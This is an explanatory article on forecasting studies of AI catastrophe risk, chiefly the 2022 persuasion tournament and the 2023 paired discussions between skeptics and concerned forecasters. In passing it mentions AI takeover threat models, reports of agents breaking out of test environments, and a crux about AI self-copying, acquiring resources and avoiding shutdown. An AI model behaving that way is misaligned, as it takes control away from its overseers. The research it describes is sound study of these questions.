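# Adversarial collaboration between AI risk optimists and pessimists

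## The dispute over AI catastrophe and the idea of adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree about a question study it together, after agreeing on the method and on what evidence would change their minds. Psychologists developed the approach to settle disputes about experimental results. Since 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how, and how well, people predict events, has applied this and related methods to the harder question of whether artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe for humanity this century.

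Most of the evidence comes from two exercises. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022, 169 forecasters estimated the chances of several kinds of global disaster and tried to persuade one another. In April and May 2023, 22 people, half doubtful about AI catastrophe and half worried about it, spent eight weeks looking for the reasons they disagreed. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call this project a structured adversarial collaboration in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

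For the "skeptical" camp, the researchers recruited people who had earlier put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1%. For the "concerned" camp, they looked for people they expected to put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe above 10%. Outside the research, people tend to call these camps optimists and pessimists, which is slightly misleading. One skeptic remarked, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

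### How far apart the estimates lie

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI models on human feedback, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that the risk of an AI takeover within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Christiano recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he was speaking as a private citizen, according to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026).

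Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind today's AI, is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to an interview reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He gave no numerical estimate of the risk. He dismissed recent cases of AI agents breaking out of their test environments because, he said, the environments were leaky and badly designed, and the agents were doing what people had asked them to do.

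Less famous experts mostly fall between these positions, and nearer to LeCun's. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly surveys specialists about AI, including the chance that it will cause a global catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity. In May and June 2026, the panel's median expert put that chance at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. Across all the panel's questions, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the variation in expert forecasts to disagreement between individuals and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. When the institute put a similar question about catastrophe to four leading AI models in September 2026, their estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, with a median of 6%, three times the human experts' figure.

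The spread of estimates is a practical problem for anyone building a risk model, which a government, an insurer or an AI developer might use to decide how much attention a danger deserves. Such a model usually multiplies the probability of a loss by its size, so an error in the probability causes a proportional error in the result. If a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, the expected toll is at least 16 million deaths at a probability of 2% and at least 200 million at 25%. Averaging the estimates doesn't solve the problem, because the mean of 25% and 0.1% is about 12.5%, which is neither person's view and depends almost entirely on the higher number.

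There is also a case against using a single probability for AI risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the uncertainty comes mainly from ignorance rather than randomness. Its example is a die that you know has a star on one face and might have stars on as many as four. You can be confident of a 1/6 chance of rolling a star, but the chance could be as high as 4/6. CSET recommends reporting both numbers, which it calls Belief and Plausibility. If CSET is right, finding out *why* two informed people disagree may be more useful to a modeller than a better way of averaging their answers, which is roughly the argument for the exercises of 2022 and 2023.

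### What counts as a catastrophe

Some of the distance between the estimates comes from people answering different questions.

Forecasters need a threshold for *extinction*. The 2022 tournament's organisers defined it as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with the institute. They defined *catastrophe* as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and the expert panel now uses much the same threshold.

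*Existential catastrophe* is the hardest of the terms to define. Many writers use it for any permanent loss of humanity's prospects, including a future in which people survive but no longer have a say. Rosenberg and colleagues needed outcomes that forecasters could estimate the probability of, so they counted only extinction and "unrecoverable collapse". They defined collapse as either world output below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or a human population below one million, starting before 2100 and lasting at least a million years without a break. World output today is above $100 trillion a year.

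An *AI takeover*, which is Christiano's worry, is another distinct event. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition from a lecture in Toronto: AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and a person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in the process, but his definition doesn't require deaths. If AI systems took over but left a billion people alive in a booming economy, that would meet his definition but would not count as an existential catastrophe in the 2023 exercise.

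Much lower thresholds for catastrophe produce much higher estimates. The University of Queensland (2026) reported on experts who thought that, without action over the next five years, 18 of 24 types of AI risk were more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes. "Catastrophic" there covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights, a much lower threshold than the one behind the panel's 0.3% by 2030. The panel's own experts also give high estimates for less severe events. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives a 62% chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage.

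I think differing definitions explain less of the dispute than one might hope. A consistent forecaster must give the death of a tenth of humanity within five years at least as much probability as extinction, leaving aside an extinction too slow to kill that many in any five-year period. Amodei, who gives extinction 25%, must therefore give the panel's milder event at least 25%, while the median expert gives it 2% by 2050. Putting everyone on the same definition makes this particular gap wider.

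### Forecasters, experts and cruxes

The exercises recruited superforecasters and domain experts. A *superforecaster* is a generalist with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions. The label comes from forecasting tournaments that the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who co-authored both AI studies, helped to run. A *domain expert* is someone recruited for professional knowledge. In the 2022 tournament, domain experts included published AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study existential risk in general.

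Neither superforecasters nor AI experts earned their qualifications on questions like this one. Most of the evidence for superforecasters' skill concerns geopolitical events up to two years away, and in one long-running competition the average question stayed open for 214 days. Rosenberg and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how much accuracy declines over many decades. Experts on neural networks have no special record of predicting how governments or armies would respond to a dangerous machine.

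Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so the researchers turned to questions that can be answered sooner. They call the long-range question in dispute the *ultimate question*, or U. In 2023, U was whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A *crux*, or C, is a shorter-term question whose answer would change somebody's probability for U. An example is whether testers will find before 2030 that an AI system can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

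To find out whether something is a crux for a person, one asks for *conditional forecasts*: the probability of U on the assumption that C happens, written P(U|C), and the probability on the assumption that it doesn't, written P(U|¬C). Those have to fit together with the person's overall estimate:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(¬C) × P(U|¬C)

Rosenberg and colleagues give an example in which a concerned participant starts at 25% for U and thinks some reassuring development has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the participant would drop to 6.2%; if it doesn't, they would rise to 29.7%. These answers are coherent because 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. They are also informative because they commit the participant to a specific change of mind by a specific date.

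People often use "crux" for anything that would change their mind, however improbable. Rosenberg and colleagues call a question a "red flag" if it concerns an event that would change beliefs a lot but is very unlikely to happen. An AI system killing a million people next year would change almost everybody's beliefs, but few expect it, so asking about it reveals little about why two people disagree today. The aim of the exercise was to find questions about events that had a fair chance of happening and would have a fair effect on beliefs.

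Conditional forecasts can also test whether the dispute is mainly about how fast AI will improve. The 2026 panel gave estimates for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers; in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. Two people who shared that expert's view of the danger, but were each certain of a different scenario, would therefore give estimates that differ by a factor of five. That difference is too small to take anyone from "not at all" to 25%, so something besides speed must be dividing the camps.

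### Where the method comes from and how it works

Histories of adversarial collaboration usually start with a dispute in the 1980s between the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, who had conflicting findings on whether people are more committed to a goal, and perform better, when they help set it. In 1988 they published four experiments that they had designed together, with Edwin Locke as a neutral third party, and the experiments explained why their earlier results differed. They had no name for their method. About ten years later Daniel Kahneman developed a similar procedure without knowing of theirs, and he may have been the first to call it adversarial collaboration.

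Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, define adversarial collaboration as a practice in which opposing scientists "jointly design decisive tests". Often a neutral moderator is there to keep the exchange from turning into a contest and to press each side when it is evasive. Before arguing for their own position, each side has to state the other's view in a form the other would accept. Once both have done so, misunderstanding is no longer a good explanation for any remaining disagreement. The parties also agree in advance on what kinds of experimental or observational data would move each of them towards the other. Without that agreement, a researcher who dislikes a result can always claim afterwards that the test was bad.

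The dispute over AI fits these rules awkwardly. Latham and Erez could run experiments on their disagreement, but nobody can run one on human extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments also suit the subject badly, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good stand-ins for the long-run outcome are hard to find. The 2023 exercise replaced the joint experiment with a joint search for cruxes that will resolve by 2030. Participants could still commit in advance to what would change their minds, but they had to wait some years for the results. The 2022 tournament was further from the original model, since its organisers chose the questions and relied on rewards to get people to share their best arguments.

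In 2009, well before either exercise, Tetlock and Gregory Mitchell argued that adversarial collaboration is easiest to arrange where it is least needed, among respectful opponents who have testable theories and agree on how to test them. They argued that it is hardest where a field has no agreed way to show that a view is wrong and the camps have resorted to attacking each other's character. Such attacks are common in public argument about AI risk. In the interview with Forlini, LeCun called Amodei "deluded" and later "crazy".

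### Motivated reasoning

*Motivated reasoning* means weighing evidence by what one would like to be true, or by what suits one's group or interests. A person may do this sincerely, searching an unwelcome argument for flaws but accepting a welcome one with little scrutiny.

Both camps can be suspected of having a motive for their views. LeCun says that many people working in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he means effective altruism, a philosophical movement with a strong interest in the risks of AI. But LeCun has a new AI company himself. Jensen Huang, who calls warnings of human extinction nonsense according to Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026), runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI systems run on. Amodei also runs an AI company, so his commercial interest might be expected to push him towards reassurance, though some critics think that talk of danger makes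 the product sound powerful. Arguments about motive can go on indefinitely without showing whether AI is dangerous, because people with a motive are sometimes right.

Kahneman and others recommended adversarial collaboration partly to limit this sort of bias, and it understandably looked promising for AI. If participants state in advance what would change their minds, and it then happens, they have to change their view or explain to their opponents why they haven't. When someone caricatures the other side's view, a person who holds it corrects them on the spot. Anyone can compare the numbers recorded at the beginning and the end to see who moved and by how much, without guessing at motives.

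Long-range forecasters lack the quick feedback on accuracy that keeps short-range forecasters honest. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe two ways people might behave without it. They might be Bayesian agents, who revise their probabilities methodically with each new piece of evidence, or people of limited rationality, who seek confirmation of their views more freely as the risk of embarrassment recedes. Four months of discussion with well-informed opponents should look different in the two cases, but a participant who doesn't change their mind isn't necessarily biased. They may have already heard every argument, or may have found the new ones weak.

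## The 2022 tournament and its rewards for persuasion

In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, an economist who directs research at the Forecasting Research Institute, traces the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to 2021. He and Philip Tetlock were looking for systematic estimates of the largest dangers to humanity and found hardly any. People mostly cited the philosopher Toby Ord's own estimates in his book *The Precipice*. Karger and Tetlock wanted a large group of people to answer identically worded questions, and their team spent about six months on the definitions alone.

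Tetlock's team advertised for participants under the heading *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*. They asked for at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks and offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. About 500 people applied. Of the 169 who took part, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts, including 32 experts on AI. Hadshar reverses the numbers of superforecasters and experts, but this must be a mistake, because the tables in the same write-up contain forecasts from 88 superforecasters.

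### Four stages

Participants first worked alone, estimating the chance that AI, nuclear war and other dangers would cause a catastrophe or human extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each person also answered a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions, such as how much money developers would spend on the largest AI training run by 2024. They explained each forecast in a written *rationale*.

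The organisers then put superforecasters and experts into separate teams. Each expert team included people from all the fields, so a nuclear specialist might have had to defend an estimate to a climate scientist. After discussion, participants revised their forecasts. In the third stage the organisers merged the teams, and superforecasters and experts argued with one another for the first time. In the last stage each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and revised its own if it had learned something new. By the end the participants had written more than five million words.

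Forecasting stopped on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Keeping the groups apart at first let the researchers record each group's views before the other could influence them. It may also have made persuasion harder. One participant wondered afterwards whether strong team identities had encouraged stubbornness. The participant also noted that the superforecasters and experts only met after months of work, when people were tired and the organisers no longer required them to post.

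### How to pay for a forecast about 2100

For questions that would resolve soon, the organisers set aside grant money to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030. They used a *proper scoring rule*, a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If you believe an event has a 30% chance and say so, your expected score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If you say 50% to seem cautious, or 10% to seem confident, it rises to 0.25. Someone who believes *p* and reports *q* expects to score worse by (*q* − *p*)².

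This doesn't work for 2100, because few people will work harder for a bonus due in 78 years. Karger and his colleagues therefore used *reciprocal scoring*, which pays people for predicting what other careful forecasters will say. John Maynard Keynes described a similar incentive when he compared investing to a newspaper beauty contest in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick. In the design paper that preceded the tournament, Karger and colleagues proposed randomly dividing highly accurate forecasters into separate teams and having each team predict the median of the other's forecasts. The teams could then learn how well they had done within days, even on a question about 2100.

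As an example with invented numbers, suppose team A and team B each estimate the chance of some disaster by 2100. Each member of team A will receive $100, minus $4 for every percentage point between their prediction and team B's median. Ana, on team A, has studied the subject and thinks the chance is about 5%. She can't talk to team B, but she knows that its members are capable and have access to the same evidence, so 5% is also her best guess of their median. If she predicts 5% and the median turns out to be 7%, she gets $92. A prediction of 20% would have earned her $48. Suppose she then finds good evidence that the danger is nearer 10%. If she expects team B to find it too, she should raise her prediction, so the reward gives her a reason to look for evidence.

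The payment is easy to abuse if the organisers are careless. If the two teams can talk, they can all agree to write 1% and collect $100 each without reading anything. They may not even need to talk if there is an obvious number to choose, such as a famous published estimate. In game theory both arrangements are *equilibria*, meaning that nobody can earn more by changing only their own answer, and so is honest study. Karger and colleagues say the organisers must make collusion impractical and lazy guessing unattractive, so that honest study is the only equilibrium left.

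Something like the famous-number problem may have affected the tournament. The background material for the AI question mentioned Ord's estimate of 10% and a similar one by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A participant who put the chance of extinction from AI at 22% suspected that many others had treated those figures as the "doomer" position and hadn't wanted to go above them.

Reciprocal scoring also gives no reward for being right when everyone else is wrong. If an argument convinces Ana that the chance is 30%, but she knows team B will reject it, she does best by predicting 5%. To deal with this, the tournament asked participants for several answers to each long-range question: their own belief, and separate predictions of what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Only the predictions of other people's answers earned money. Hadshar lists the payment among the tournament's advantages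 over ordinary surveys, but Karger told Rodriguez that the institute's report relies mainly on the unpaid answers. The well-known figures for 2100 therefore did not directly affect anyone's bonus.

The evidence that reciprocal scoring improves accuracy comes from questions with checkable answers, so the same test can't be run on forecasts for 2100. In an earlier experiment, Karger and others divided 1,500 members of the public into three equal groups. One group had no reward for accuracy, another earned money for being close to the truth, and the third earned money for being close to the forecasts of a set of superforecasters. Rodriguez and Harris report that the two paid groups did about equally well and both beat the unpaid one.

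In the tournament, superforecasters scored better than experts on this measure, and within each group the high scorers gave lower estimates of extinction. The median estimate of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters (16 people) and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts (only five people). These results don't necessarily show that the best judges are the least worried. Hadshar notes that superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts, and that the superforecasters' whole advantage came from predicting one another. Superforecasters are a small community who have spent years discussing forecasts together, so they may just know each other's habits.

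The last reward was for persuasion, with cash prizes for the people whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful. The recruitment notice had asked for explanations that would change people's views "in the right direction", but the vote measured only which explanations teammates liked. On a question about 2100, a team can tell a sound argument from an appealing one only by judgement, which is the thing in dispute. The prizes gave people a reason to explain themselves clearly and politely, but no reason to change their own minds.

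### The estimates

The table gives median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100. In the rows for AI and nuclear war, the experts specialize in that danger.

| Cause | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Causes outside human control, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| All causes | 6% | 1% |

The two groups agree almost exactly in the row for asteroids and similar hazards, where there is a long historical record to consult, and disagree on risks that lack such a record. This is evidence against the simple explanation that experts are just more easily alarmed or worse at handling small numbers.

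The experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity, was 12%, and the superforecasters' was 2.13%. For catastrophes of all kinds, the medians were 20% and 9%. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, at 4%, but they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Dividing the extinction median by the catastrophe median gives a rough estimate of the chance that a catastrophe would go on to kill nearly everyone: for superforecasters, about 18% for AI and 2% for nuclear war, and for AI experts, 25% for AI. The two groups therefore disagreed much more about whether AI would cause a catastrophe than about how one would end.

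The experts and superforecasters were much further apart, in relative terms, about the near future. The experts' median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters' (0.02% against 0.0001%). It was about 37 times as high for extinction by 2050 and about eight times as high for extinction by 2100. Both groups expected very capable AI within the century. Their median dates for an advanced system, defined by a long list of abilities, were 2046 for the experts and 2060 for the superforecasters. They disagreed more about the consequences. The experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

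A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. Hadshar reports that under this assumption, the superforecasters who replied raised their estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Even with this shared assumption, the experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters'.

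The gap between the two groups mattered less when the researchers asked how to allocate resources. Both groups gave AI the largest share of a hypothetical extra $10,000 for reducing these dangers, and of the time of 100 new researchers. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters put nuclear risk first when asked to divide $50 billion in a world that was not yet spending anything on these dangers. Hadshar suggests that they favored AI for extra money because they saw it as neglected, even though they thought it deserved less than nuclear risk in total.

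### How far each group moved

In the first stage, before any discussion, the AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap had roughly halved, from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the ratio between the medians had fallen by only about a third, from 12 to about eight.

All of the narrowing came from the experts. The superforecasters also lowered their forecasts, which took them slightly further from the experts trying to persuade them. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if the experts had heard a good argument from the superforecasters, but Karger is wary of that reading. The change would be statistically significant if the forecasts were independent, but forecasts from people who have discussed a question for months aren't. Karger also thinks that news during the tournament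 about growing attention to AI safety could have reassured the experts. More experts than superforecasters dropped out, so some of the apparent change might come from who was left.

Morris, who wrote up the institute's plans for further work, says the organisers had expected argument to bring participants to similar probabilities, but this didn't happen on the questions where they had disagreed most. In the journal article on the tournament, Karger and colleagues conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views. We don't know whether discussion worked better on nearer events, because too few people gave both an early and a late answer to the shorter-range questions. Karger counts this as a flaw in the design.

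### What the public said, and how the question changed it

The institute also put the extinction questions to several hundred members of the public, recruited through the survey site Prolific. Their median forecasts for extinction by 2100 were 2% from AI and 5% from any cause. Both figures lie between those of the superforecasters and the experts, and Karger at first thought that asking random people online might have been enough.

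The researchers later asked the same people to answer in odds ("1 in X") instead of percentages, and gave them a list of eight or ten unlikely events with known probabilities, such as death by lightning. The median estimate for AI-caused extinction fell by a factor of about 600,000, to 1 in 30 million, though nobody had told the participants anything new about AI. The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million.

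One explanation is that people have little feel for small numbers, and that 2% is how a person answering in percentages writes "very unlikely". Karger's example is Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. She told the *New York Times* that she was an optimist about AI, then put the chance of extinction at around 15%. Another explanation is that the list influenced people's answers. When the researchers removed the least likely events from it, several people chose the lowest number that remained. Because the researchers introduced the list and the switch to odds together, the test can't show how much each contributed.

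Reference points can also help people estimate small probabilities. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American would die of a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed below one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is about 1 in 50,000.

By the time of the interview, the institute hadn't tried the test on superforecasters or experts. They may well be less suggestible than the public, since superforecasters work with probabilities all the time and many of the experts already had a view. But the AI experts' median was only eight times the superforecasters', so even a small fraction of the effect on the public could explain the whole gap if it influenced one group more than the other. The two groups' agreement about asteroids is some evidence against this, because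 both handled a tiny number there, though they also had a historical rate to work from.

### Complaints about the debate

Participants were often unimpressed by the discussion. One, who was classed as a superforecaster but didn't think he deserved it, said only about a third of his group took part in the debate. A member of that group had argued that humanity couldn't go extinct unless God decided to end the world. Other participants came across forecasters who gave an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. Damien Laird published a critical account of the tournament, and a teammate said Laird had described their shared experience better than he could himself.

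Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the arguments stopped being productive after a couple of weeks, although the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months. He blamed the 59 questions, and would have preferred to spend the time on a few points, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. He wrote that many superforecasters assumed recent progress was hype of the kind that had led to disappointment before, and that he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who thought it a great mystery how an AI could understand cause and effect. McCluskey referred him to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and that person could then imagine the problem being solved. A participant on the other side complained that most of the worried people had only a surface knowledge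 of machine learning and hadn't read the best criticisms of their position.

McCluskey concluded that most of the changes of mind during the tournament may have been "the blind leading the blind". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

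Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who takes AI risk seriously, raised a different objection. He said that many participants had never before encountered the argument that AI could cause human extinction, and that some of the "AI experts" might have been people who build robot arms. He thought a couple of months was too little time to absorb the argument while also answering dozens of other questions. One of his readers replied that the arguments are not that difficult, and that the participants had probably understood them and found them implausible. The published numbers are consistent with both explanations.

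The strongest advocates on both sides may also have stayed away. Karger suspects that some of the experts who worry most about these dangers would rather spend 50 hours reducing them than forecasting them. He also knows of three superforecasters who declined because they thought the experts were wrong and expected the exercise to be dull. If both kinds of refusal were common, experts and superforecasters as a whole disagree more than those who took part. Karger doubts that losing worried experts changed the results much, since his experts' estimates resemble those in earlier surveys, but those surveys may have missed the same people.

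Karger read the exchanges as they happened and accepts part of the criticism. He says some exchanges were excellent and others resembled two ten-year-olds arguing about something neither understood. In one recurring exchange, an expert cited Ord's book, a superforecaster asked why anyone should trust one philosopher's opinion, and the discussion stopped there. He also says that critics can always argue that participants should have spent longer, and that he knows of no study of these dangers in which experts spent more time. If he ran the tournament again, he would ask fewer questions and give the arguments more structure, perhaps with someone to notice when two people were stuck and help them find out why.

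## Eight weeks of paired discussion in 2023

The Forecasting Research Institute's next exercise had much of what Karger wished the tournament had included. It ran from 1 April to 31 May 2023 with 22 people, 11 from each camp, compared with 169 in the tournament. Moderators steered the discussion, which centred on one question, whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

Some readers of the tournament's results shared Alexander's doubts about how well the participants knew the arguments, and others suspected that the experts spent too much time among people who agreed with them. Rosenberg and colleagues reasoned that if misunderstanding was the problem, enough good conversation should bring the estimates closer together.

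### From the reading list to the closing survey

The organisers first asked the skeptics to read *Most Important Century*, Holden Karnofsky's essays on how AI could make this century decisive for humanity, and other material recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project. Everybody then gave a first forecast on the main question, with written reasons.

Most of the discussion took place on a private online forum, where moderators opened threads on the main points of disagreement and stepped in a few times when the tone became combative. In one thread a skeptic, whom the researchers call Eve, attacked a well-known thought experiment in which an AI told to make as many paper clips as possible kills everyone for resources. Eve cited an engineer at the technology company Yandex, who argued that developers routinely train AI systems to prefer modest solutions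 that use few resources, which would rule out such extremes. Wesley, from the concerned camp, replied that worried researchers mostly didn't hold the view Eve was attacking, and linked to a paper arguing that systems with limited goals can seek power too. Eve accused Wesley of not engaging with the argument. Three days after Wesley's first reply, Eve took the blame for the heated tone, and Wesley suggested looking for a question precise enough to forecast.

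Another discussion made more progress. Flint, a skeptic, thought extinction unlikely because an AI would have to consider humans "worth maximum persistent effort to extinguish us". Pascal, who was concerned, asked whether it would matter if the job took less than 0.1% of the AI's resources. Flint said it would. Claire, another skeptic, pointed out that people mostly leave ants alone but might not if getting rid of them all took that little effort. Pascal thought that if AI raised world output by 15% a year for 30 years, without radically new technology, causing extinction would still take more than 0.1% of its resources. At 30% a year for longer than that, he thought it might well take less. The discussion had moved from what an AI would want to how much power it would have, which is easier to forecast.

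Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with one member of the other camp. They had to summarize each other's views and then look for cruxes. The institute's staff moderated about 35 of these calls, each an hour long, and a few pairs talked without a moderator. Most of the skeptics also attended three question sessions with specialists in AI risk, from DeepMind, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and Open Philanthropy. The concerned participants had no comparable programme of skeptical reading and speakers. This imbalance was a reasonable response to critics who thought the superforecasters uninformed, but it meant the project did less to test whether the concerned camp had missed something.

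Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks the organisers turned about 11 of the most promising into forecasting questions and asked for "flash" forecasts, which were supposed to take about ten minutes. Participants gave a conditional forecast only for the case where the event happened, and the researchers calculated the forecast for the case where it didn't. The flash rounds produced 33 questions, and four more received about an hour's work each. On a typical flash question the researchers had usable answers from five to eight of the eleven concerned participants.

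The organisers asked participants for three to ten hours a week and paid them by the hour, up to the ten-hour limit. The median skeptic worked 80 hours, the paid maximum over eight weeks, while the median concerned participant worked 31, nearer the minimum of 24. Some people carried on unpaid.

### Whether the camps understood each other

A closing survey asked participants for the three best arguments put forward by each side. Rosenberg and colleagues sorted the answers into themes and compared the arguments each camp listed for its own side with those its opponents listed for it.

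| Argument, as its own camp made it | In the other camp's summary? |
|---|---|
| *For lower risk* | |
| Many things would have to go wrong by 2100 | Yes |
| Killing everyone is hard | Yes |
| Theory deserves little weight without real examples | Yes |
| People will probably learn to control AI | Roughly |
| There is little evidence that AI would want to do mass harm | No |
| 2100 is too soon | No |
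| *For higher risk* | |
| Many things would have to go right for humanity to survive | No |
| Past rates are a poor guide to something so new | Yes |
| AI is progressing quickly | Yes |
| AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek power and resources | Yes |
| Making AI pursue the goals people intend is hard | Yes |
| Competition makes developers careless | Yes |

The skeptics reproduced five of their opponents' six themes, and the concerned participants reproduced four. Taking the concerned side's point of view, a skeptic named Blake wrote, "Their smug dismissiveness notwithstanding, the risk-skeptic team has provided no convincing argument" against the idea that AI systems will tend to seek power. The survey asked only for the best three arguments, so the gaps in the table don't necessarily mean that anyone had failed to listen. A few concerned participants did mention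 a missing theme in passing, such as the delay in getting AI into the economy.

The skeptics' one omission may still matter. It was the first theme on the concerned camp's own list, as a reader pointed out beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary, and it is the reverse of the first theme on the skeptics' list. An outcome that depends on five independent events, each with an even chance, has a probability of about 3%. The skeptics think extinction requires many things to happen, while the concerned think survival does. Someone could repeat all the other arguments correctly and still not see why their opponent's estimate is so different.

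In a call with Wesley, Blake put the chance of existential catastrophe at about one in a thousand. He also said that current safeguards didn't look sufficient and that he didn't know whether better ones would arrive in time. Wesley agreed with both points but said, "I just don't get one-in-a-thousand out of that." The moderator suggested that Blake was leaving a lot of probability for outcomes nobody had thought of, and Blake said that might be fair. Wesley asked why nearly all of those outcomes should be good. Time ran out before they settled on a crux, and Blake compared the search for something that would change his estimate to pinning jello to a wall.

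The researchers judged whether the summaries matched. They did not ask participants whether the other camp had understood them, which is the stricter test that adversarial collaboration usually involves. They also asked how satisfied participants were with the other camp. Seven of the eleven skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied and one was dissatisfied. Among the concerned, six were satisfied or very satisfied and three were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. Some participants commented that the other side misunderstood their arguments or had its facts wrong.

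In their summary, Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate evidence" that poor engagement and misunderstanding don't explain the dispute. In their conclusion, they call it "strong evidence". "Moderate" seems about right. The participants plainly knew the other side's arguments, which wasn't clear of everyone in the tournament, but the survey couldn't show whether they understood how those arguments led to a probability.

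### Where the forecasts ended up

The table gives each camp's forecasts of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed version of the study in December 2025.

| | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Skeptics, end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
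| Concerned, end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The last mean is probably an error, because the individual forecasts that Rosenberg and colleagues list average 23.4%. The lowest number in the table was a typo, which the participant later corrected to one in a million.

Among the concerned participants, six lowered their forecasts, five left them unchanged and none raised them. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one made no change and one only corrected a typing error. The skeptics' median rose while their mean fell, because the mean depends heavily on the few people with the highest forecasts, and the two skeptics who started highest both lowered theirs.

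Each group had eleven people, so its median was the sixth-highest forecast. In both groups, one person's revision accounts for the change in the median. The same concerned participant held the middle forecast both times, moving from 25% to 20%. Without that revision, the concerned median would have stayed at 25%. The skeptics' median would have stayed at 0.10% if one participant had not gone from 0.1% to 0.12%.

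### The reasons people gave

The participant who went from 25% to 20% did so because relevant people had taken the risk more seriously in recent months than expected. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, and regulators and the public were starting to react. Another concerned participant halved their forecast, from 60% to 30%, partly because public opinion had shifted and most of the field's leading figures had just put out a joint statement. A third went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, which they had left out of their original model. These three account for 38 of the 55 percentage points by which the concerned camp's forecasts fell in total.

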